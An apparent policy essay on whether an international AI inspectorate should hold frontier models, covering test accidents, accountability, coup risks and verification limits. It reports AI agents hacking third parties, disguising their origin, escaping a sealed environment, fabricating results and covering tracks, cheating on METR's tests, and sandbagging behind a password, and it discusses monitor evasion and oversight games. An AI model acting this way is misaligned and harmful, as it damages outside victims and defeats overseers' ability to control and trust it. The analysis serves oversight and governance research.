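Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the test, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training improved the newer models or they recognise that they are being tested. If they recognise the test, the lower figure is weak evidence of what they would do to a real network.

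An agency can isolate its tests so that safety doesn't depend on how the models are inclined to behave. Isolation would probably have prevented the AISI and Irregular cases. But in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw and escaped from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. For the most capable agents, inspectors would therefore want machines with no physical connection to outside networks.

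Holding the weights can make accidents during testing less likely, although it also makes theft by outsiders more damaging. With query access, the test environment needs a connection to the host's model, and that connection is a possible way out. An agency with its own copy, or a facility under joint custody, can run the entire test offline.

### What an international agency would add

Developers already run these tests, so an agency that ran its own would mostly add more tests with familiar risks. It could add very few if it sent inspectors to watch the developer's tests instead. But some of the consequences would be worse for an international body.

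Suppose the agency, working in a neutral country, tests an American model with its filters off, and the model breaks into a hospital's network in China. The hospital's technicians detect the intrusion, but the model has disguised its origin, as the agent in AISI's most serious case did. Chinese officials might suspect American intelligence, or conclude that the agency spies for Washington, which the history of UNSCOM would make easy to believe. The agency could show them the log of the run, but it would have to convince them that the log was complete, and the developer might object to sharing it because it contained trade secrets.

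It is also unclear who would pay for the harm. The developer supplied the model without its filters, a contractor may have built the test environment, and the agency chose the task. Each could blame the others, and if the agency had legal immunity, the hospital might be unable to sue it. In the 2026 cases, AISI and Anthropic contacted the victims themselves. Anthropic did so three days after identifying its first three incidents, which might be too slow during a crisis between two nuclear powers. The parties to an agreement could require a warning to the affected state within a few hours, and pay into a compensation fund before the first test.

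The agency could also lose its access after an accident. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It kept external tests of unreleased models on hold for "several weeks", Reuters reported, and announced on 31 August that they had resumed under the new rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some of their training after the incidents, according to Nolan (2026).

Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI early access, although similar American organisations got it, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Nobody has confirmed the reason, which may have nothing to do with the July incident. British officials worried that American companies were becoming more protectionist. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

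METR's access grew instead. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its tests. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Accidents can evidently make a developer want more outside scrutiny, at least from an evaluator it trusts and has chosen.

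If an agency had a treaty right of access and developers could not suspend its tests, a dangerous series of runs might continue while diplomats argued. But if developers could suspend the tests indefinitely, a state with something to hide could use a minor accident to keep inspectors out for months. A sensible rule might halt only the tests that use agents, for a fixed period, while inspectors continued with written questions and document checks.

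The analysis model could also cause accidents, especially if it worked as an agent inside a state's data centre. By May, METR had documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and The Decoder notes that some fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. A fabricated result in an inspection could lead to a false accusation against a government, and if an agent strayed into the operator's other systems, it would look like sabotage. Running the model on a disconnected machine, which protects the state's secrets, would also keep it out of those systems, and inspectors could check every suspicious finding against the original records themselves.

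## What power would the agency gain, and who could check it?

No one intended the accidents of 2026, but people inside an agency, or a state with leverage over it, could misuse its models deliberately. The models would give the agency one new kind of power and strengthen two that any inspectorate already has.

The agency's new power would be the ability to use the models, for example to find flaws in software. Like other inspectors, its staff would also know a great deal about every member, including how much computing power it has, which of its safeguards fail and which of its laboratories are behind schedule. Under a strict agreement, their report of a violation could lead to penalties or halt a training run.

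One of the agency's findings may be worth more than a frontier model. A false finding that halted a data centre with 100,000 chips for 60 days would cost the operator $288 million, if an hour of one chip's work is worth two dollars, an invented but plausible price. It would also give a rival laboratory a two-month gain on the operator. An agency without an AI model could make the same false finding, but if the finding rested on a meter reading, the accused state could answer with a reading from its own meter. The state would struggle to rebut a conclusion that a model had drawn from a million records, especially if the agency kept the records secret.

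| Who abuses the power | Using the models | Using knowledge of members | Using the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Has agents break into a critic's email | Hints at a damaging file to win a vote | Delays a finding against a friendly state |
| Insider | Sells time on a model to criminals | Sells test results to a rival developer | Alters a log so that a laboratory fails |
| Host state | Seizes the machines | Taps the building's connections | Threatens staff before a report is due |
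| Supplier state | Hides a backdoor in a model, or switches it off | Reads the questions that inspectors send | Supplies a model that overlooks its own violations |
| Majority of members | Votes to spy on a state outside the agreement | Votes itself access to a rival's files | Halts a rival's training on thin evidence |

Most of these abuses break the agency's rules, so an investigator could identify them. But a majority of members could abuse their power while following every procedure, by outvoting the victim. A director's misuse of knowledge would also be hard to catch. A director who wants a second term needs votes, and a private remark to a minister about their country's failed safety test could win one without leaving a record.

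### What 300 agents could do

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms in September 2026. An agency limited to 300 agents would have 1 per cent of that number, and Anthropic has other computing power besides this platform. The agency therefore could not compete with a leading developer at research.

Three hundred agents are still a large staff. Running nonstop, they would work about 2.6 million hours a year, the same total as 1,460 people working 1,800 hours each. An hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's, depending on the task.

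The number of agents matters less in hacking than in research, because an attacker needs only one way in. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Suppose each attempt to attack a well-defended real network has a 1 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. With 30,000 attempts success is practically certain, so using a hundred times as many agents adds only 5 percentage points. Real attempts would not be independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and a defender who notices the first attack can block many of the others. This lowers the 95 per cent figure and also makes additional copies less useful.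 In AISI's July runs, a single agent was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions.

The agency would also know where to attack members' data centres, because its inspectors would have seen how the machines are connected and perhaps which flaws the operators had not repaired. With a plan of the network, an insider running ten AI agents could do more damage than an outsider running a thousand without one.

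A great power would gain little from taking over this capacity. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), for example, Anthropic engineers reportedly already help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A small host state without such models would gain much more, and so would a criminal with a contact on the staff.

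### Could such a body help someone seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the best-known argument that AI could make coups easier. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Anyone who seizes power has so far needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. If AI systems can do these people's work, a small group no longer needs their consent.

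Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, which would appear to serve everyone until it acted on that loyalty. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI abilities in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They think heads of AI companies, heads of government and military officials are the most likely to try.

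An inspectorate commands no soldiers and governs no territory, so it could hardly stage a coup itself. But the argument about replacing staff still applies. A director of a conventional agency who wants to accuse a state falsely needs inspectors to write the report, and any of them may refuse or talk to a newspaper. If 300 AI agents did the analysis, the director might need only two or three people to cooperate.

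Even if the agency trained no models itself, the models it received could have secret loyalties. A developer, or a government with power over one, could supply an analysis model that did excellent work but overlooked one company's training runs. The agency would then miss those runs and unknowingly help someone else gain power. It could reduce this risk by giving the same records to models from two rival countries and investigating any differences in their answers.

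Exclusive access is the weakest of the three concerns, because the developer always has any model it lends the agency and usually has a better one. But an agency that held several developers' unreleased models, all without safety filters, would have a collection that no government or company could match. Testing the models one at a time removes this concern and most of the risk of many models being stolen at once.

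Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should merge their most ambitious AI work. Its clearest argument against merging is that the leaders of a single project would have no domestic rival with similar systems to watch and restrain them. Merging could intensify or ease international racing, and it could strengthen or weaken security.

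Most of this argument does not apply to an agency that only inspects, because the developers remain separate and keep competing. But it applies fully if the agreement bans everyone else from having models above some level of ability and lets the agency keep such models for testing. The agency would then be the only lawful holder of the strongest AI in the world, even though it had trained none of it. So besides forbidding the agency to train models, the agreement should forbid it to keep any model that its members are banned from having, except for the few days or weeks a test requires.

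### The plans of 1946

Governments have considered giving one international authority control of a dangerous technology before. In March 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by advisers to the US State Department, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the dangerous nuclear plants. These included reactors and separation plants like the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge, which had made the material for the first atomic bombs. Countries and companies would keep the work that could not quickly lead to a weapon.

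Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers worried about what would happen if a country seized the Authority's plants. They did not expect an international force to prevent it, and thought any guard could be "little more than a token". They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among the countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. A seizure would also unmistakably warn other countries, and the country responsible would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. Keeping stocks small, and diluting them where possible so that they were unsuitable for bombs, would lengthen the delay.

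The Authority would answer to an organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council. The advisers compared this supervision to how US congressional committees control budgets and investigate departments. They also wanted the Authority to take over only the work that security required.

Little of the protection against seizure carries over to AI, though keeping the stock of models small still helps. Sites in several countries could hold the same models, so a state that seized one site would not gain a model the others lacked. But it could begin using the model that day instead of a year later, and might have copied it undetected long before. Each additional site would also be another place to steal from. Training models to refuse dangerous requests, the counterpart of diluting the stock, does not work either, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

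The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out controls, which reversed the order in Baruch's plan.

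The Soviet Union objected partly because the American plan would have required it to open its territory while the United States still had bombs. The advisers had told the American government that American plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so that the country would be in "a favorable position" if the plan broke down. The Soviet Union also expected to be outvoted, since most members of the new body would be friendly to the United States. Without a veto, it could not have stopped them from directing its industry or punishing it.

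In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. Stalin already had a bomb programme, so perhaps no plan would have satisfied him.

China could make both objections to an AI agency today. If American companies kept the leading models while inspectors entered Chinese data centres, the transition would favour the United States. If members could halt a training run by majority vote, Beijing could object that many of them were American allies. The United States could likewise fear being outvoted in an agency where nearly 200 states each had one vote. Giving both countries a veto would protect them, but the agency could then penalise only other states for what it found.

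### What a supplier can switch off

In June 2026, a US government order stopped Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days, showing how a government can use its control over a supplier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter on 12 June, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter covered even the company's foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern.

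Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the technique exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the government had published no evidence that outsiders could weigh against it. Biometric Update noted that it was still unclear how anyone could review such a restriction.

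A few days before the order ended, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Chatham House reports that Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but that the EU lost access within days. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, according to TNW.

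The US government attached conditions when it lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models. According to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity to it. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions, a power some European lawmakers called a "kill switch".

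An order of this kind could divide an agency's staff. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, American inspectors could have continued while their foreign colleagues lost access. That might have hurt the agency more than a complete shutdown, because other members would have had reason to distrust everything the Americans found in the meantime.

The supplier would also learn about the agency's work. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get past the safeguards, so with ordinary access, an agency's questions would stay on the company's computers for that long. Inspectors who tested a model's hacking ability might look like malicious users, whom the company has promised to report to the US government.

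A University of Surrey press release on a paper about the June episode advises countries to negotiate guarantees of access between governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. A treaty would give the United States more reason not to suspend access suddenly, but it could still do so. China could do the same through its own developers. The agency could be sure of keeping a model only if it had its own copy or used an open-weight one, and it would still depend on a supplier for newer models and chips.

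### Holding the agency to account

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), the political scientists Grant and Keohane say that accountability requires someone with the right to set standards for those who wield power, judge their conduct and punish failures. Accountability works after the event, though fear of punishment may also prevent abuse, whereas checks and balances require several parties to agree before anyone can act.

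Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. The first is *hierarchical* accountability, in which superiors discipline or dismiss subordinates. This would help against a dishonest inspector but not a dishonest director, and it weakens as AI models replace staff, because models have no careers to lose.

In *supervisory* accountability, member states oversee the organisation, as at the World Bank, where a board of state representatives sets policy. This would probably be the strongest of the seven forms of accountability for an AI agency, and the case of José Bustani shows how strong it can be.

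Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director of the OPCW, and its members had reappointed him unanimously in 2000. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove him, accusing him of mismanagement and of being confrontational. Bustani replied that the United States wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty banning chemical weapons, which would have led to inspections there and weakened the case for war.

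A special session dismissed him in April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year, the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies, ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages. By then his successor had been in office for about a year.

The dispute was about what a director's job is. Grant and Keohane distinguish an agent, who should do what the members want, from a trustee, who should perform the duties of the office even when the members dislike it. Their example is judges, whose duties include resisting those who appointed them. The head of an inspectorate has to be able to do the same, because the inspectorate investigates its own members. The tribunal protected that independence formally but not in practice.

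*Fiscal* accountability works through the budget. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that Britain's AISI has almost $90 million a year and the main US federal body for testing AI has only $15 million. If an international agency had $90 million and one member paid 22 per cent, as the United States did at the OPCW, that member could remove about $20 million by withholding its dues. It could threaten to do so to stop either an abuse by the agency or an inspection.

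#### Immunity in court

Legal accountability would be weak unless the founding agreement provided for it. After cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, the victims' lawyers alleged that the United Nations had brought in peacekeepers from Nepal, where cholera was common, without screening them, and had let sewage from their base reach the country's main river. In its filing in a later case, *LaVenture et al v. United Nations et al*, the US government summarised the claim as about 9,000 dead and 700,000 injured.

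About 5,000 victims first asked the UN for compensation. Its lawyers rejected the claims in 2013 as "not receivable", according to the mailing-list post *UN accountability and "international jurisdiction"*. The victims then sued in New York. The UN did not appear in court, and US government lawyers argued on its behalf.

Under the treaty on its privileges, the UN is immune from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives that immunity. Another section of the treaty requires the UN to provide appropriate ways of settling private claims. *Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti* treats these provisions as an exchange in which the UN gets immunity and claimants get another remedy. But in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that immunity didn't depend on providing that remedy, because the treaty's only exception is an express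 waiver. The UN therefore kept its immunity even if it had failed in its duty to the cholera victims.

That December the secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, apologised and asked governments for $400 million to help Haiti, but they paid only a small part of it. If an agency's model damaged a hospital's network, the hospital could end up in the same position as the Haitian families. The founders of a new agency could instead waive its immunity in advance for damage to outsiders and name a court or tribunal to hear the claims. They could still protect inspectors from prosecution by a state that disliked their findings.

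#### Markets, peers and reputation

*Market* accountability comes from investors and consumers, and the agency would have neither. The nearest equivalent is a developer's ability to withhold a model, which would give power to the companies the agency is supposed to inspect.

*Peer* accountability is more promising. National institutes and independent evaluators could repeat some of the agency's tests and say publicly whether they got the same results. The agreement would have to give them access to the same version of the model. They could not check a conclusion drawn from a state's secret records, where errors would be hardest to see.

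*Reputation* plays a part in all the other mechanisms and is sometimes the only check. Damage to its reputation ended UNSCOM, but only after years of undisclosed spying. The public would have very little evidence for judging an agency that must keep most of its work confidential.

The Haiti case involved an organisation that nobody could hold to account, while the OPCW case involved one that a powerful member could pressure. Grant and Keohane explain the difference by arguing that multilateral organisations are highly accountable, but mainly to powerful states and hardly at all to the people their decisions affect. An AI agency would probably follow that pattern, so a small state or a laboratory wrongly accused of a violation would have much more to fear from it than the United States or China would.

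### The case for a capable inspectorate

If the agency is given no power, developers and governments keep that power. Sobhan reports that a US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for developers to offer the US government a new model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Other governments have no comparable view of what the leading American companies are building. A competent agency would give them one, and could warn all its members if a company or government was using AI to escape control.

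Davidson and colleagues propose sharing access to powerful systems among several independent parties as one way to prevent coups, so that no leader has exclusive access. An agency could be one of those parties. It might also be the only party able to test a government's model for secret loyalties, since that government would have little reason to look for a model's loyalty to itself.

International bodies may be no less accountable than companies, despite the common complaint that they answer to nobody. Grant and Keohane cite a 2003 comparison of seven campaigning organisations, six companies and five multilateral bodies, which found no significant difference in their overall accountability scores. The comparison is small and old, but it gives no reason to think a company that holds frontier models is easier to control than an agency that does.

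Whether the agency could restrain anyone depends on how it gets its models. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said of AISI that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", according to TNW. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If so, Washington may see foreign testers who want early access as trying to govern American technology from abroad.

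PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that would give testers more leverage. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union would share testing facilities and require tests before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets. A company would then submit its model to reach those customers, and the US government could stop it only by forbidding profitable sales. The approach would work much less well for models that a government keeps for its own use.

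The argument for a capable inspectorate most strongly supports letting it test other people's models, which requires only temporary access. It gives little support for letting the inspectorate keep a permanent collection of models or run a large number of agents with internet access.

### Which limits would work

A *computing limit* restrains work that needs scale, such as mass surveillance or the agency's own AI research. The agreement should limit chips as well as agents, and update the chip limit as software improves. If better software halved the chips an agent needed each year, equipment bought for 300 agents could run 2,400 after three years. The limit does less to prevent hacking, because a few agents may be enough. Keeping the machines off the internet matters more there than limiting their number. The limit could also slow an urgent inspection of a large data centre, so the members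 might allow a temporary increase that ends automatically with the inspection.

Under *divided control*, such as joint custody, no one person or state can use a model alone. How well this prevents abuse depends on how many people must agree. Suppose each of five key-holders has an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing to take part in abuse. If any one can act alone, the chance of abuse is 41 per cent. If three must agree, it falls to 0.9 per cent, and if all five must agree, to 0.001 per cent.

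Unanimity makes obstruction easy, though. If each key-holder also has a 10 per cent chance of blocking a proper inspection, a rule requiring all five would stop 41 per cent of inspections, while a rule requiring three would stop only 0.9 per cent. Requiring three of five therefore looks much the best choice if the key-holders act independently. If three of them are allies who always act together, the chance of abuse goes back up to about 10 per cent, so the choice of key-holders matters at least as much as their number. Grant and Keohane make a similar point about networks of officials, which restrain their members only if those members have different interests and otherwise tend to collude.

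The members should divide the three powers as well as the keys. The inspectors who know a state's secrets could report their evidence to a separate body, which would decide on penalties but control no models. A director could then no longer halt training directly over a private grudge. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would also judge the evidence for themselves, which would weaken the agency's findings but make a false one easier to expose.

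*Outside review* needs people who can see the complete logs and do not report to the director. The World Bank has an inspection panel that checks whether the bank follows its own policies. An AI agency could have a similar panel that takes complaints from states, companies and outsiders who have been harmed. Even if the panel sampled only one hour in every thousand of the 300 agents' work, it would have more than 2,600 hours to examine each year. It would probably need an AI model to choose the samples, and that model should come from a different supplier. The panel should be small because its members would see secret records.

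*Expiry dates* put the burden on those who want the agency to keep its powers. The agency's permission to hold a particular model could end after each test, and its authority to hold any models could end after three years unless the members renewed it. But a state that planned to cheat could wait for the vote and block the renewal. The agreement should therefore let only that authority lapse, while ordinary inspections continue. It should also schedule the vote well before the expiry date, so that the other members have time to respond to a sudden refusal.

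## What would inspectors without frontier models fail to see?

An agency that never held a frontier model could not lose or misuse one, but its inspectors would miss some violations that better-equipped inspectors might find. How many they missed would depend mainly on what the states had promised.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers three things inspectors might have to establish: where the AI chips are, that known chips are not doing a large training run, and that the results of a model test are authentic. Inspectors can count chips and trace their sale with cameras, seals and delivery records. They can confirm a declared training run by rerunning part of it, or by training a small classifier on power and network readings from approved work whose code they have seen.

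Other promises are harder to check this way.

| Promise | How inspectors would check it | What they lose without a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Declare all AI chips | Count them and trace sales | Very little |
| Keep training runs below a size limit | Add up chip-hours and rerun samples | Little, unless a cheat hides the run among millions of jobs |
| Use models only for permitted purposes | Read records of use | Much of the reading |
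| Stop certain kinds of research | Read code and papers, interview staff | Possibly a lot, if AI systems write the research |
| Release no model with a forbidden ability | Test the model | Nearly everything if they cannot query the model, and some of the testing if they only lack an analysis model |

### Tests that miss an ability

If a new model scores low on the agency's questions about biological weapons, it may lack the knowledge. But the inspectors may also have worded the questions badly, allowed too few attempts, or skipped the extra training that can reveal abilities ordinary questions miss. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance *elicitation*.

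Scher and Thiergart distinguish between proving that inspectors tested the right model and making the test measure the right thing. The first problem is nearly solved in theory for basic tests, apart from the doubts about today's chips, but the second is a longer scientific task. Inspectors could therefore prove that they had tested the right model and still reach the wrong conclusion about it.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that inspectors can evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities better when they have more access to it. Inspectors who see only the model's outputs can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so their results depend heavily on which prompts they choose. Training the model further gives them a more reliable upper limit on its abilities. Seeing the probabilities behind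 each answer lets them estimate its performance more precisely than they could by sampling answers.

What evaluators find also depends on how much time they have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. They drew on published research, company practice and discussions with experts, and did not measure how many abilities evaluators miss with each kind of access. It is fairly clear that evaluators miss more when they have less time or access, but how much more is unknown.

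Even experienced testers with good access can fail to get a usable measurement. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden methods, so the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

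| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. A treaty that banned models with a time horizon above 50 hours would allow GPT-5.6 Sol under the first scoring rule and ban it under the other two.

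METR is also running out of hard tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) reports that 31 of the 228 tasks take an expert eight hours or longer, and The Decoder reports that only five take 16 hours or more. New tasks are expensive because METR usually pays experts to attempt each one to find out how long it takes. Having three experts attempt each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours of paid work.

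Owning a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have solved this. METR used the model through OpenAI's service and could already read its raw reasoning, but it didn't have enough hard tasks that the model couldn't cheat on. An analysis model might help write such tasks, but people would still have to check that the tasks measured the intended ability. MIRI thinks evaluators might catch up if an international agreement slowed AI progress, so this weakness could shrink under the agreement that the agency was enforcing.

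Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result may not describe how they behave in ordinary use.

Inspectors who could not query the model at all would have to judge its abilities from indirect evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for signs of powerful models in the economy or in military use. Inspectors would find it hard to miss a country suddenly automating much of its office work. But a government could use a secret model for hacking or AI research, two of the uses that would worry its rivals most, without attracting much attention.

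### More records than people can read

When Anthropic widened its search for serious incidents in August, it covered about 481 million transcripts. At one minute each, reading them all would take about 8 million hours, or a year's work for some 4,450 people. An agency without any AI could read a sample, which would work well for finding common violations but could easily miss rare ones. If 100 of the 481 million transcripts showed a violation, a random sample of one million would probably contain none of them.

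Sorting such records does not always require a frontier model. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the IAEA already uses modest AI for a similar job. The agency's software collects news reports, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, tags them and predicts how relevant each is to nuclear inspections. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day.

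METR checks for cheating in a similar way. A typical evaluation produces about 1,000 runs. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious ones, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR changes any score. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

An agency could copy both systems with an open-weight model. But a government hiding a training run would try to fool the agency's software, unlike the journalists whose articles the IAEA collects. The government could use its own frontier model to invent thousands of believable job names and matching engineers' notes, and the agency would have to detect the deception with a weaker model.

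### A weaker model checking a stronger one

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often a weaker overseer succeeds. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. From the results they gave each model an Elo rating, the kind of score chess players have, for each role. The overseer's chance of winning is

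p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's rating in the game and H is the opponent's. If the ratings are equal, p is 50 per cent. If the overseer is 400 points behind, p is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

However, a model's skill in a game may not rise at the same rate as its general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with a public leaderboard on which people compare models' answers. If one model leads another by 400 points, people can be expected to prefer its answer about ten times in eleven. For each role in the game, Engels and colleagues fitted a line showing how skill rises with general ability, then used the lines to estimate the overseer's success at a 400-point gap.

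| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success with a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50 per cent.

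Engels and colleagues calculated these rates rather than observing them. They assumed that a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to check a stronger one still, and that the overseers use the best number of steps. They also assumed that the fitted lines continue and that every step must succeed. An agency with a single open-weight model could use only one step, so its calculated chance of success would be the same or lower.

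The games are much simpler than an inspection. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and many of the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a person. In that game, more capable attackers produced more working flaws, but these were no harder for the overseer to spot. The study gives good reason to expect oversight to become harder as the gap grows, but it doesn't give a success rate that an agency could use for planning.

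Inspectors also have advantages that the overseers in the games lack. They can compare records with meter readings and interview engineers, and a whistleblower may come to them. They can also look more than once. A weak model with a 10 per cent chance of noticing a cover-up in any month would have a 72 per cent chance of noticing it within a year, if the months were independent. In practice, a disguise that worked in January would probably work in February too, so the real figure would be lower.

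### Research that inspectors cannot follow

A limit on the size of training runs becomes less effective as training methods improve. If a laboratory finds a way to train equally capable models with half the computing power, a run just below the agreed limit will produce a model that would previously have required nearly twice that limit. If the laboratory declares all its chips and keeps accurate records, inspectors who only add up chip-hours will find nothing wrong. Someone has to understand the research to see that the limit needs changing.

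Human specialists could probably do that today if the laboratory showed them its work. They would have more trouble if AI systems produced hundreds of such papers a month, or if the best ones used ideas that no specialist could readily follow. An older model could summarise the papers, but its summary of the important one might be wrong, and the inspectors could not easily tell.

One possible remedy is for two strong models to argue opposite sides of a question, such as whether a paper describes a forbidden method, while the inspectors judge. In Engels and colleagues' main Debate experiment, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more persuasive. This is encouraging for judges who lack the debaters' expertise, but the success rate was close to that of a coin toss. The agency would also lack access to the strong models this remedy requires.

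Scher and Thiergart expect many of today's verification methods to fail once AI systems speed up science dramatically. A superintelligent system might, for example, find a way to make advanced chips outside the supply chain that inspectors watch. Scher and Thiergart think designing methods for that situation now is probably futile.

### Relying on the developer's account

METR could not determine from its own measurements how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

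That arrangement may be good enough between a company and an evaluator that trust each other. It would be much less convincing if an American evaluator were examining a Chinese developer to determine whether China had broken a treaty.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. They regard the lowest level as the best of current practice. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system. The next level requires more access to private information and a broader look at the company. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

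An agency verifying an agreement between rival states would need something close to the highest level from the start, because a state that breaks the agreement will try to deceive the agency. The proposal's admission about the top two levels is more credible because several of its many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models. These organisations could gain from a market for audits, so they have little reason to understate what they can do.

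Developers have begun to show outsiders more. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. All four companies are American and took part voluntarily.

Evaluators can also test a model without the developer's cooperation if its weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports. METR produced three of them, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers' involvement. It arranged the other 12, on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, jointly with the developers. An evaluator therefore depends least on a developer's goodwill once the weights are public, when it is too late to prevent the release.

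### Why a stronger model cannot replace access

Inspectors with a strong analysis model may still see very little. Suppose a developer has trained a model to fail questions about weapons unless the user first types a secret eight-letter password. There are about 209 billion possible passwords. If the inspectors may only send questions and read answers, and their analysis model tries a million passwords a day, it will need more than 500 years to try them all. A more capable analysis model could make better guesses only if the letters weren't chosen at random.

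Inspectors without an analysis model might still recover the hidden ability in days if they were allowed to train the inspected model further. Charnock and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods revealed behaviour that had not been found through questions alone. In this example, the agency should ask for deeper access before it asks for a better model.

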